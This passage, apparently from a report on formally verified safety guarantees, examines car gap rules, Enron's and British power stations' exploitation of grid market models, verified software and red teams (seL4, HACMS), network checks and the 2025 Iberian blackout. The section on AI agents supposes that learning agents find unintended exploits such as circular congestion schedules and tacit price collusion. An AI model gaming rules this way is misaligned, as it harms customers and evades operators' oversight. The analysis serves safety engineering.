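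If the front car can stop instantly, the rear car has to treat it as already stopped, and the lane carries over a third less traffic than it could if the front car's braking were limited to 8 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this does not allow a normal flow of traffic.

No way of driving is safe under still weaker assumptions. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has others ahead, behind and on both sides. If any of them may swerve, the middle car cannot guarantee that it will avoid a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that forbidding a car to get into this position amounts to "staying in the parking lot", because driving on any motorway with more than two lanes leads to it.

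They respond by changing both the model and the specification. The specification now requires that the car never cause an accident, rather than that it never be in one. The braking limit of 8 metres per second squared becomes a reasonable expectation of other drivers, which they want regulators to set, rather than a physical bound. They acknowledge that if the front car brakes harder than this, the proof fails and there may be a crash. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves the gap rules for cars travelling in the same direction and towards each other, but these proofs cannot establish that drivers will meet the expectation.

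People may also change how they drive once they know the rule. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them, so a million safe miles in the first year might be weak evidence of safety in the fifth. A driver who knows that an autonomous car always restores its gap can cut in front of it without much fear. The autonomous car then drops back, which opens a space for the next driver, so it can obey the gap rule for the whole trip and still arrive an hour late.

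### California's electricity market

Engineers thoroughly understood the physics of power grids in 2000, but traders still found errors they could profit from in the model that California's electricity market used. The best-known of these traders worked for the energy company Enron. Electricity prices in the state rose to extremely high levels in 2000 and 2001.

Companies that wanted to move power across California filed schedules with the grid operator, CAISO. When the schedules would have overloaded a line, CAISO charged for using it and paid companies whose schedules ran in the opposite direction. CAISO's *Analysis of Trading and Scheduling Strategies Described in Enron Memos* (2002) explains that power followed the scheduled path in its simplified congestion model, although real electricity spreads over every available line.

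Enron's Death Star strategy exploited this difference. Suppose a line is congested with southbound power and CAISO pays $10 an hour for each megawatt scheduled northward. A trader schedules 50 megawatts north through California and another 50 back to the starting point along lines outside CAISO's system. The two schedules cancel, so no power station has to produce anything. In CAISO's model, however, the northward schedule relieves the congested line by 50 megawatts, and the trader collects $500 an hour. Enron's lawyers wrote in a memo that the company got paid "without actually moving any energy or relieving any congestion" (quoted in AccessWDUN, 2002).

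CAISO found that Enron had earned up to $2.8 million from schedules that fitted this circular pattern, and that companies including Enron had earned $14.4 million in total. Some of these schedules may have been genuine, but CAISO often could not tell because the records did not show whether they began at a real power station and ended with a real customer. It also considered Enron's practice a risk to the grid's reliability, because operators could not verify that the two flows would happen together, and cutting one schedule in an emergency could remove the source of the other.

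Enron's traders had a reason to look for the error in the congestion model, which an honest trader might never have noticed, and to trigger it repeatedly for as long as it made them money. A model that is wrong by accident once in ten thousand hours may be wrong every hour once somebody makes money from the error. The earlier formula for the probability of no model error, (1 − e)^n, is therefore unreliable if the engineer measured the error rate e before anyone had a motive to cause errors.

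FERC's staff report *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (March 2003) found significant manipulation but named supply shortages and a "fatally flawed market design" as the root causes. People disagreed about which trading strategies were abuses. Federal regulators thought two of the strategies relied on false information and nine others took advantage of loopholes, according to the Los Angeles Times article *FERC Says Enron Exploited Loopholes*. The economist Frank Wolak, a senior member of CAISO's market surveillance committee, regarded most of the strategies as ordinary trading, the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported. *Enron and the California Energy Crisis* (Nix, Decker and Wolf, 2022) quotes an admission that false schedules had allowed the traders to manipulate prices and collect larger congestion payments than accurate schedules would have earned.

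### Two British power stations

People can exploit a system without planning or even intending to. In Great Britain, the grid operator uses a market called the Balancing Mechanism to pay power stations to change their output at short notice. When a line is close to its limit and only one station is in the right place to relieve it, that station can charge almost any price.

The gas-fired power station at South Humber Bank was in this position between October 2019 and May 2021. A gas station that reduces its output saves fuel, so it normally pays the operator part of the saving. South Humber Bank bid much less than most other gas stations, so it kept more of the saving. Utility Week reports that the operator had "little choice" but to accept, and that it accepted more bids from this station than from any other generator in the country. The regulator, Ofgem, concluded that the station's owner,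 EP SHB, had gained an excessive benefit and ordered it to pay £23.63 million, according to Current±'s *Ofgem orders EP SHB to pay £23.63 million*. EP SHB said it had not known that its bids were accepted because of a network constraint. Ofgem found no evidence that the company had meant to break its licence.

Beatrice, an offshore wind farm, later agreed to pay £33 million. According to New Power's *Beatrice Offshore Wind Farm to make redress payment of £33M*, the wind farm avoided certain repayments when the operator reduced its output, and kept much of this money instead of passing it on through cheaper bids. The company called the breach inadvertent, and Ofgem accepted that it may have faced some genuine uncertainty.

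In both cases the model of the network could have been exactly right. The line really was close to its limit, which gave the owner bargaining power.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to make gaming unprofitable. One of Enron's tricks was to schedule an export that relieved a congested power line, collect the payment for it, and cancel the export after the market closed. Enron earned $54,000 this way on three days in June and July 2000. CAISO, California's grid operator, banned the practice the day after the third and reported in October 2002 that it had not seen it again.

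Enron's Fat Boy strategy was harder to stop. Enron scheduled up to 1,000 megawatts of power for customers who did not exist so that it could deliver the surplus at the real-time price. In September 2000, CAISO made this less attractive by changing how it settled payments. Enron's inflated schedules fell sharply late that year but came back between August and November 2001. CAISO also noted that the power was real and helped fill a gap left by utilities that had understated their demand. Banning only Fat Boy would have left operators with a larger gap to fill at the last minute.

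A specific ban works only against tricks that somebody has already discovered, so regulators add general bans. California's market rules had included a general ban on gaming since 1998, two years before the crisis. In Britain, Ofgem's *Consultation on Inflexible Offers Licence Condition* (2023) describes how some generators extended high prices far beyond the hours of peak demand. A station may cancel its planned output and then offer to run at a high price. If it has to stay on for several hours once started, the grid operator pays that price for all of them. Ofgem's *Final Decision to introduce Standard Licence Condition 20B* (2023) prohibits generators from using such technical limits to obtain "an excessive benefit". Prices were high again two winters later, and Ofgem (2025) reviewed them and assessed the new rule. High prices can have causes other than gaming, so their return does not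 show that the rule failed.

"Excessive benefit" is deliberately broad, which lets Ofgem act against schemes that nobody foresaw. But a verifier can't check a phrase like that before an action. Someone has to judge the case afterwards, and a penalty years later deters only people who expect it. If a company has a one-in-five chance of being caught, the total penalty must be more than five times the gain to deter it.

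A modeller can also leave money out of the guarantee and prove only that the equipment stays within its physical limits, whatever anyone bids. Suppose two power stations of 60 megawatts each share a line that can carry 100 megawatts. A model that lets each station produce anything from 0 to 60 megawatts covers every strategy its owner could choose. This arrangement fails verification because the stations could produce 120 megawatts together, but it passes if an automatic switch disconnects one of them before the line overloads. The proof then holds whether the owners act from greed or carelessness. It doesn't limit customers' bills, which were the harm in the South Humber Bank case. If the specification also requires supply to meet demand, the operator needs enough reserve to do without these stations, because the model has to let their owners withhold power.

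If the guarantee has to cover the market, the modeller can treat the participants as adversaries and look for a rule that works even against their worst moves. The verified collision-avoidance game for ACAS X treated the other pilot this way, but still had to limit how sharply the other aircraft could turn. In a market, the equivalent limit is a complete list of what traders may do. If the list had included filing an export but not cancelling it, the proof would have been valid but would not have covered traders who cancelled. An operator can look for such omissions by paying people to attack the rule in a trial market before launch, much as ARIA's cybersecurity programme pays independent teams to attack software. Treating everyone as an adversary also restricts honest participants, just as a bank that assumed every customer was a fraudster would approve very few payments.

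### When the other participants are AI agents

Many of the participants on a power grid may soon be machines. SAGEflex, one of the two Oxford projects that ARIA funded, concerns the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries that the British grid is expected to gain. The University of Oxford says central control of so many devices would be too complex, so the researchers are studying multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which devices learn by trial and error to make local decisions that work well together. Grid operators have so far not adopted this method because it lacks safety guarantees.

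Learning agents make it harder to treat customers as a statistical load. People plug in their cars at different times, so their demand partly evens out. But if twenty cars on one street run the same software, they may all start charging in the cheapest minute. At 30 amps each, they would draw 600 amps through a cable that is safe up to 400. In terms of performative prediction, identical software raises ε and brings the reaction closer to a jump, where a stable forecast may not exist. Software can also react much faster than people. With the unstable forecast in the earlier table, the cable took four evenings to overload, but agents that responded to a new forecast every half hour would overload it in two hours.

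Agents that learn to maximise profit can also find exploits that nobody intended. In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed that simple pricing algorithms in a simulated market learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. An agent paid for relieving congestion could find circular schedules in the same way. A regulator looking for written evidence of intent would find none, and a fine would stop the agent only if its owner changed its objective or switched it off.

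AI agents are easier to handle than people in one respect. An operator can put copies of the actual agents into a simulator and watch how they respond to a new rule, which nobody can do with a town's residents. The results are valid only until an owner updates the software or the agents learn something new, the same problem planners had when their inverter models went out of date. Limits built into the hardware last longer. If each of the twenty chargers has a circuit that holds it to 15 amps when the street is busy, the cars draw at most 300 amps in total at those times, even if their software changes.

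## Software and network configuration

Software and computer networks follow rules that people wrote. The designers of a programming language decide what each instruction does, and network engineers choose the settings that determine where equipment sends data and what it blocks. So if model-based guarantees are practical in any domain, they should be practical in this one.

### A world model inside the specification

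A small program shows what ARIA meant when it called the world model for verified software "implicit in the specification logic". Suppose the program stands between an AI system and the pump of the town's water tank. It receives a number r from the AI system and sends a number to the pump, and its specification is:

for every number r, the program sends a number from 0 to 20, and sends r itself if r is already in that range.

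The phrase "for every number r" is a world model in which the AI system may send any number. No nondeterministic model could be broader, and this breadth has no drawback because the program can handle every case. Verification also requires a description of what each instruction does, which the definition of the language provides, so nobody has to collect data.

Those definitions matter because computer arithmetic differs from arithmetic on paper. An eight-bit counter cannot hold a number above 255, so it stores 250 + 10 as 4. A program that uses such a counter to check for an overfull tank would report that the tank is nearly empty. A verifier can catch this mistake because the language's designers specified how the counter behaves.

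The simplification no longer applies when the specification refers to something outside the computer. For example, the verifier needs the balance equation again to prove that the tank never overflows.

Even a specification that covers only software can be hard to write. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) compares a compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, with a kernel, the core of an operating system. A compiler is correct if the translated program behaves as the original allows, but nobody has found a similarly short definition of a correct kernel.

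### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified kernel, seL4, is a microkernel, meaning it contains only the part of an operating system that must have full control of the computer. Its roughly 10,000 lines of C code needed about 480,000 lines of proof. According to Fisher and colleagues, the team spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, eleven proving it correct and nine improving the tools. ARIA gives a higher total of about 27 person-years.

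The main proof shows that the code does only what its abstract specification allows. In the terms used for physical systems, the specification is a proven overapproximation of the code's behavior. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes further proofs of isolation, which show that a program running on seL4 can change only the data that the access policy allows it to change, and can never gain more authority than the policy gives it. An operator who wants to bound an AI agent's actions needs this kind of isolation.

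The verified kernel passes messages between programs nearly as fast as a similar unverified kernel, taking 227 processor cycles compared with 206.

### HACMS and its red team

Before DARPA's HACMS programme put verified software into its vehicles, a red team of professional testers attacked the original versions. The team took control of a small quadcopter in flight and could have crashed Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots, or flown it wherever they liked.

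Engineers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software and proved that it has three properties. The software never uses memory in the unsafe ways that many attacks rely on. It drops every message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials. Every authenticated, well-formed message that reaches the quadcopter eventually takes effect at the motor controller. The red team had six weeks and access to all the source code and design documents, but could not break in.

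In the second phase, the defenders put seL4 on the computer that handled communications and flight plans, and left an ordinary, unverified camera program running beside the critical code. This phase was harder on them because the testers started inside the vehicle, with full administrator rights over the camera's partition. The testers destroyed the camera program during a flight but could not get out of the partition or disturb the flying. In February 2017 the helicopter itself flew a mission while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked it, and the safety pilot on board never touched the controls.

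HACMS assumed the hardware was correct, and its rules barred the red team from touching the vehicles. A radio jammer could still have stopped messages from arriving. The three proofs did not cover whether a command was sensible, so a quadcopter that obeyed an authenticated command to fly into a hillside would have satisfied all of them. In the third phase, engineers added a verified monitor that kept the vehicle inside a set area. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the argument from the kernel's proofs to a whole vehicle's security was still informal.

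### Designed systems and found systems

HACMS worked partly because the engineers could change what they were verifying. Fisher and colleagues advise against trying to verify existing code, because someone has to infer the required properties from it, whereas a programmer who expects to prove new code correct can structure it to make the proof easier. They also advise against verifying everything. In HACMS, for example, the camera software stayed unverified in its partition.

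A modeller has to accept found systems, such as rivers and immune systems, as they are. Much software is almost a found system too. A bank with millions of lines of old code can read every line, but it may no longer employ anyone who knows what the code was for, and it cannot easily redesign the code.

Weaker checks work on larger programs. Facebook's tool Infer analyses millions of lines of code and processes each change in under ten minutes, but it checks only for null pointer exceptions and resource leaks. According to Fisher and colleagues, the strongest methods in 2017 could handle programs of about 100,000 lines, and only with expert labour.

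### Routine checks on large networks

Network configurations allow strong checks at much larger scale because the rules are simple, even when there are millions of them. A firewall typically reads five fields in each packet of data, which total 104 bits and allow about 2 × 10³¹ combinations. That is too many to test one at a time, but a solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, can check whole sets of them at once.

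Suppose one rule admits senders with addresses from 0 to 99, and a later rule blocks addresses from 50 to 149. If the first matching rule applies, address 70 gets through, although whoever wrote the second rule meant to block it. A solver finds the conflict by checking whether any number is both at least 50 and at most 99.

*Validating datacenters at scale* (Padhye, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) reports that Microsoft has used a tool called SecGuru for such checks since 2013. SecGuru can determine, for example, whether an access policy permits certain traffic and exactly how two policies differ, according to *Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies*. A second tool checks the forwarding tables that determine where each device sends packets next. It runs more than five billion solver queries a day across all of Microsoft's datacenters, according to Microsoft Research's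 *Network verification*.

Amazon's tool Zelkova checks who may use a customer's data and programs, for example whether a policy allows public access. Its solver needs an exact definition of "public". One condition Zelkova uses is that the policy admits more than a set number of internet addresses (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024, *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies*). A policy that admitted fewer addresses would not count as public under this condition, even if all of them belonged to criminals.

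Operators can also check a change before they make it. Tantsura (2022) compares two ways to do this for Microsoft's Azure network. Simulation computes the new forwarding tables from a model of the routers and covers an entire region of around 10,000 routers in minutes. Emulation runs each router's software on a virtual machine. It takes about an hour and covers only part of a datacenter, but it can expose errors in the simulation's model. Few physical domains have such a convenient way to validate a simulator.

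Google's *Libra*, which presents a checker for very large networks, points out that an accurate snapshot of a network's state is difficult to take because forwarding tables change constantly. Suppose switch A sends its traffic through B until a cable fails, after which B sends its traffic through A. A checker that reads A's table before the change and B's table after it will find a loop between the two switches that may never have existed.

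These methods are less common outside the largest companies. *Aether* (2026), which proposes using AI agents and a digital twin to check network changes, says operators still rarely use most open-source verification tools.

### What the seL4 proofs take for granted

Every software proof ultimately depends on assumptions about the physical world. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions for the kernel.

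| Assumption | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of low-level ARM assembly code are correct | A programming mistake when the kernel starts or finishes a task |
| The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts | Tampering, overheating, or a cosmic ray that changes a bit |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly | Out-of-date data in fast memory |
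| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right state | An error before normal operation begins |
| Devices with direct access to memory do not misbehave | A faulty network card that overwrites the kernel |
| The model includes every channel that can leak information | Differences in timing |

The developers note that they worked out by hand which conditions the kernel must meet for memory to behave normally under virtual memory, the mechanism that separates programs from one another. The proof checker cannot verify that they found all of these conditions.

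They argue that a short list like this makes it much easier to decide whether to trust the system, because people can concentrate on a few specific claims instead of thousands of lines of code. That is right for most of the list, since a hardware engineer can review 340 lines of assembly or leave out a risky device. The exception is the last assumption, which the developers know is false. It affects only the proof that programs cannot learn one another's secrets.

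### Why timing fell outside the proofs

A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. Suppose fetching an item takes 1 nanosecond from the cache and 100 nanoseconds from main memory. A program reads item A if a secret bit is 0 and item B if the bit is 1. An attacker who can also read item A then measures how long the fetch takes. If it is quick, the secret bit is probably 0.

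In a typical formal model, reading an item returns the correct value and has no other effect. The model has no variable for time or cache contents, so two runs that differ only in these look the same to an observer in the model. A proof that a program keeps a secret can therefore be valid even though the program leaks the secret through timing or the cache. This kind of leak is called a side channel.

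In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, which combines cache timing with speculative execution. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched stays in the cache. An attacker can trigger a wrong prediction that makes the processor access secret data, then detect the traces in the cache by timing memory accesses. Earlier proofs generally relied on the processor's official specification, which treats discarded instructions as if they had never run.

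Chip designers knew about caches and speculative execution but deliberately left both out of the specified results of a program, so that programmers could use the same rules while chips became faster. This abstraction was sound for the values that programs compute but not for the time they take. The rules for software are therefore known only for the effects that someone specified.

NICTA (2013), the laboratory that developed seL4, stated in slides that its proof of the kernel did not cover timing channels, almost five years before Spectre became public. Researchers have since designed time protection for seL4, a set of mechanisms that give programs separate shares of the hardware. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, worked on proving that the C code uses only the addresses it should, which is one step towards verifying these mechanisms.

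Extending the proofs to hardware will also require better descriptions of processors. ARIA notes that manufacturers typically specify a processor's instructions only in prose, in documents hundreds of pages long, and that ambiguities become apparent when two implementations disagree.

### Where the bugs were

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified programs that keep copies of the same data on several computers. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. More than eight months of searching found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered, although mature unverified systems have many bugs in their protocols.

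All 16 bugs were therefore in parts that the proofs assumed to be correct. Fonseca and colleagues place them at the interface between verified and unverified components, which was typically only a few hundred lines long.

One of the systems, Chapar, assumed a reliable network but sent its updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. If a user stores the value 20, replaces it with 5, and the network then delivers the first update again, the server resets the value to 20. A nondeterministic model that allowed duplicates would have exposed the problem, and network engineers have known for decades that duplicates occur. The bugs in the verification tools were more worrying, because two of them could make a verifier accept an incorrect program.

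The three systems were research prototypes, so the study is weak evidence about how often verified products fail, but the pattern matches other evidence. Fisher and colleagues write that researchers who tested C compilers with random programs reported 325 bugs. The few in the verified compiler CompCert were all in its unverified front end and its model of the hardware. Six processor-years of testing found no errors in the verified part.

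This pattern makes testing more efficient. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that tests mainly the interface, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

### Traffic, radio and broken cables

An operator can record the entire configuration of a telecommunications network. But ARIA's 2024 list of candidates included three telecommunications tasks that depend on much more than configuration: controlling radio beams to save energy, managing the links that connect radio masts to the rest of the network, and long-term planning.

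Network traffic obeys an accounting identity, because every packet that enters a router leaves it, waits in its memory or gets dropped. If a router can store 0.1 gigabits, receives up to 12 gigabits a second and sends on 10, its memory fills in 0.1/2 seconds, or 50 milliseconds, at the maximum rate. The calculation is the same as for the factory tank, but the guarantee lasts for 50 milliseconds instead of ten minutes, which is too short for a person to step in. The operator can instead limit each source so that the total never exceeds 10 gigabits a second. This protects the link, but some customers will get less capacity than they want at busy times.

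Radio is less suited to formal guarantees. In empty space, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so a phone twice as far away receives a quarter of the power. In a city, engineers fit the exponent to measurements. It might be 3.5, in which case the phone receives about one eleventh of the power. The fitted relation is only an average, since a passing lorry can block the signal and a customer can walk into a lift. A model that allows for all of this cannot guarantee that a call continues, but it can support a narrower guarantee, such as a limit on the power that each mast transmits.

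Even checking a configuration takes a lot of computation when the check must cover equipment faults. An operator may need to know whether the network still works after any one, two or three cables fail. *Astragalus* (2026) reports that one provider's simulator can compute the forwarding behaviour of a network of 2,000 devices within five seconds. If that network had 3,000 cables and each case took the full five seconds, one computer would need about four hours to check all the single failures, 260 days for the pairs and 700 years for the triples. Better algorithms avoid much of this work, but the operator still has to decide how many failures to allow for. One digger can cut two cables that look independent in the configuration if they lie in the same trench.

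### The Facebook outage

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unavailable for about six hours. According to the company's account, published the next day, engineers doing routine maintenance issued a command meant to assess the capacity of the backbone, the private network between its data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres. A bug in Facebook's tool for auditing such commands had let it through.

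Facebook's name servers, which tell other computers where to find its services, automatically stop announcing themselves to the internet when they lose contact with the data centres. This is sensible when one site has a fault and others can take over. But when the backbone went down, every site lost contact at once, and all the name servers stopped announcing themselves.

A configuration check can test whether every data centre remains reachable after a change. People designed both the command and the name servers' rule, so a model could include them, and this kind of check could have caught the initial failure. The checker failed, as did the verification tools in the study by Fonseca and colleagues. A proof that the checker is correct would be valuable here.

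The length of the outage had other causes, none of which appear in a router's configuration. Engineers could not undo the command remotely because it had disabled the network they needed to reach the data centres, and the loss of the name servers had broken many of their internal tools. They had to travel to the sites, where physical security slowed them down. They also had to restore services gradually, because each data centre's power use had fallen by tens of megawatts and a sudden return might have damaged electrical systems.

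Checking a network before and after a change can also miss problems that occur during the change. In an Azure outage in January 2023, according to BTW Media, a change made routers recompute their forwarding tables, and they could not forward packets correctly until they finished.

### Proofs written with AI

The work of writing proofs has been the main obstacle to verifying more software, and AI systems are starting to reduce that work. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, whose results ARIA cited in its May 2026 call, off-the-shelf language models were given only a specification and had to produce a program with a valid proof. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean. Newer models probably do better.

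A proof generator that succeeds 44% of the time is more useful here than a detector of false sensor readings that is right 99% of the time, because a trusted checker rejects incorrect proofs. A failed attempt wastes computing time but does not weaken the guarantee. However, the checker does not test whether the specification is correct, and the benchmark supplied the specifications.

Networks offer a similar advantage, because operators can test a proposed repair quickly. *Astragalus* describes a method that builds candidate repairs from settings already present on similar devices and then checks them. Each of the seven real incidents its researchers encountered needed changes to at most three lines. Microsoft Research is also considering AI systems that infer an operator's intentions from old configurations. This would save labour, but a years-old configuration mistake could become part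 of the specification.

AI also helps attackers. ARIA reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious. As verified code becomes more common, attackers will probably turn to the layers beneath it. ARIA's funded teams were due to start their first eight-week cycle on 1 September 2026, so the independent red team's first attacks should come in mid-October. The results of these attacks will be better evidence than any benchmark, because the red team can attack the assumptions as well as the code.

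### The five features

The verdicts below apply to software designed with verification in mind and to whole telecommunications networks, including their traffic, radio links and equipment.

| Feature | Software | Telecommunications networks |
|---|---|---|
| Known laws or accounting identities | Has: designers fixed the rules for what programs compute, though not for timing | Partly has: forwarding rules and packet counts are exact, but radio reception in a city depends on fitted relations |
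| Measurable state | Partly has: engineers can inspect a program's memory, but most models omit caches and other hidden parts of the processor | Partly has: operators can record the configuration, but forwarding tables change during a reading and records may not show shared trenches |
| Bounded actions | Has: a verified kernel can limit what each program changes | Partly has: operators can restrict commands and transmitter power, but undoing a bad command may require the network it disabled |
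| Existing simulator | Has: engineers can run the program itself, though models of processors still contain errors | Partly has: simulators of forwarding are fast and emulation can test them, but they do not cover radio conditions or cut cables |
| Little strategic human behaviour | Only appears to have: a proof can cover every input, but attackers look for what its assumptions omit | Only appears to have: ordinary traffic resembles a statistical load until an attacker floods a link |

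## Power grids, process plants and road vehicles

Engineers who want guarantees for power grids, public roads and most factories have to start with the ones that exist, whereas programmers can rewrite a program that is too hard to verify. Engineers understand the physics of all three well, so the difficulties mostly come from equipment that doesn't behave as documented, quantities that are hard to measure, and human behavior.

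### Balancing supply and demand

Suppose an AI system adjusts the output of power stations and batteries every few minutes. The specification is that the grid's frequency and voltages stay within their limits for the next half hour and that no customer loses power.

Conservation of energy is a strong starting point for modelling a power grid. The heavy rotating parts of generators store energy, and if customers use more power than the stations supply, the difference is drawn from this store and the frequency falls. Suppose the machines store 90 gigawatt-seconds at Europe's normal frequency of 50 hertz. The stored energy varies with the square of the speed, so at 49 hertz they hold about 86.4. If a station that supplies 1 gigawatt fails, the same calculation as for the factory tank shows that the frequency takes at least 3.6 seconds to fall to 49 hertz. Batteries that respond within a second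 can stop the fall before then.

Grid operators also have good instruments and mature simulators. Their models represent the network itself better than what is attached to it. Operators model customers' demand with fitted relations and can't see the output of many small generators. Inverter software can respond in ways that the simulators omit, as the Odessa disturbances showed, and power companies react to prices and sometimes manipulate them. Several of these weaknesses contributed to the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025.

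### The blackout of 28 April 2025

More than 50 million people lost power in the Iberian blackout, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Spain and Portugal lost their entire loads, 25,638 and 5,900 megawatts respectively, Digital Substation reports. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a summary published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by voltages that were too high.

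Voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment without doing useful work. A long line that carries little current produces reactive power, which raises the voltage, while a heavily loaded line consumes it. To keep the voltage down, operators rely on generators to absorb reactive power and can also connect large coils called shunt reactors.

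Spain's rules required conventional power stations to absorb more reactive power when the voltage rose. Solar and wind plants instead absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the power they generated. At a ratio of one to five, for example, a plant generating 500 megawatts absorbs 100 megavars of reactive power. If it cuts its output to 250 megawatts, it absorbs only 50 megavars, and the voltage rises even if it was already too high.

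The table combines times from ENTSO-E's summary and Power Magazine.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | Power and voltage oscillate across Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | A slower oscillation spreads across the European grid |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise while solar and wind plants reduce output |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with the loss of 355 MW |
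| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with the loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Plants in several provinces disconnect, with the loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

In its report *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica traces the first oscillation to a solar plant in the province of Badajoz and suspects a fault in the plant's controls. The operators damped both oscillations by cutting exports to France and Portugal and connecting more lines, but this left each line carrying less power, which raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some of the shunt reactors because the oscillations had temporarily lowered the voltage. At 12:32 only about 58% of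 Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to connect the rest by hand.

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage towards the level at which the next plant would disconnect. Suppose plants disconnect at 435 kilovolts, 437, 439 and so on, and each loss raises the voltage by 3 kilovolts. The first loss takes the voltage from 435 to 438, which disconnects the second plant. That loss raises it to 441, which disconnects the third, and so on until none are left. If each loss raised the voltage by only 1 kilovolt, the voltage would stop at 436 after a single loss. The same circuit laws hold in both cases, but the outcome depends on the plants' settings and on how much reactive power the remaining equipment can absorb.

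### What the operator's planning assumed

Red Eléctrica (2025) said its daily planning always assumed that every generator complied with the voltage rules. This assumption was explicit and anyone could have checked it, but it was false. The expert panel found that several large conventional generators reached the required level of reactive power less than 75% of the time. The rules set no response time, and generators that fell short faced no financial penalty.

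A more cautious model would have used what the plants had delivered in the past. Suppose the grid needs 1,000 megavars of absorption and each plant must by law provide 100. Ten plants are enough if they all comply. If past measurements justify counting on only 60 from each, the operator needs 17, and customers pay for seven extra plants to run.

Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten thermal plants for voltage control, according to the Spanish government's account, La Moncloa's *Council of Ministers* (2025). One generator became unavailable the night before, and Red Eléctrica did not replace it, according to the *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute. EPRI counted fewer scheduled voltage-controlling units that day than on any other day in 2025.

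The two organisations disagree about the hours before the collapse. Red Eléctrica found nothing significant before noon, whereas EPRI found that voltages in several places had already risen into the emergency range. Neither is disinterested, since Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations in Spain, paid for EPRI's review, and Red Eléctrica was running the grid.

The official voltage limit was itself a poor safety specification. Most of Europe keeps this part of the grid at or below 420 kilovolts, but Spain sometimes allowed up to 435. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. A grid at 434 kilovolts was therefore within its limit but only one kilovolt below the point at which some generators were allowed to disconnect. The warehouse robot is in a similar position when it has not yet hit the wall but can no longer stop. Some plants also disconnected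 at voltages below those the rules required them to withstand, and some did so instantly, with no delay to let a brief spike pass.

Grid operators normally plan to meet the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single component. This is a nondeterministic model of equipment failure. Red Eléctrica says the events of 28 April went beyond the criterion because many things went wrong together. But most of the plants that disconnected in the last 30 seconds did so because the voltage was too high, and their disconnection raised it further. In a model with the plants' true settings, some of these losses would have been consequences of the first loss rather than separate failures, so a simulation of one failed transformer might have shown the cascade.

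### Generators that nobody could see

At about 12:22, demand as seen from the main grid was about 845 megawatts higher than expected. Red Eléctrica attributed 152 megawatts of this to plants that report their output and nearly 700 to generators smaller than 1 megawatt, including rooftop solar panels. It cannot observe these small generators, so when a rooftop panel stops and the house draws more power from the grid, the operator sees only higher demand.

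Net demand rose again by about 317 megawatts in the minute before the first large loss. The cause may have been rooftop panels disconnecting, customers using more electricity or both, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout new expert panel report reveals*. The available meters couldn't tell these possibilities apart, which makes them indistinguishable states in the control-theory sense, but they lead to different predictions. A further rise in voltage will probably disconnect more panels if high voltage is already disconnecting them, but it won't if demand rose only because customers used more electricity.

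The investigators could not fully answer such questions even afterwards. pv magazine reports that local network companies had no measured production data for generators below 1 megawatt, and that some plant owners said they had no fault records. But data from two inverter manufacturers showed that rooftop systems disconnected as the voltage on the main grid rose. A safety proof could have covered the unmonitored panels by assuming that all of them might disconnect at once, but the operator would first have needed to know how many there were.

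The electricity market added to the problem, although nobody was gaming it. When Red Eléctrica reduced exports, it bought cuts in output from whichever plants offered them most cheaply, and the market ignored where in the country those plants were. The cheapest offers came mainly from solar plants in the south. Cuts there reduced the load on more of the lines towards France, and the plants absorbed less reactive power as they reduced output. Red Eléctrica also describes solar plants that change their output within seconds when prices change, faster than the rest of the grid can adjust.

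### A fallback for the wrong emergency

A backup has to take control before harm becomes unavoidable. On 28 April, the grid lost the Granada transformer 57 seconds after the final rise in voltage began, and Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism 22 seconds later. The operators had already asked for another gas-fired station to help control the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start.

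EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage during the morning. In many control rooms, software checks the grid's security every five or ten minutes, so a rapid series of actions can take place between checks. A gatekeeper running on the same schedule could not have assessed any of the final minute's events before the collapse.

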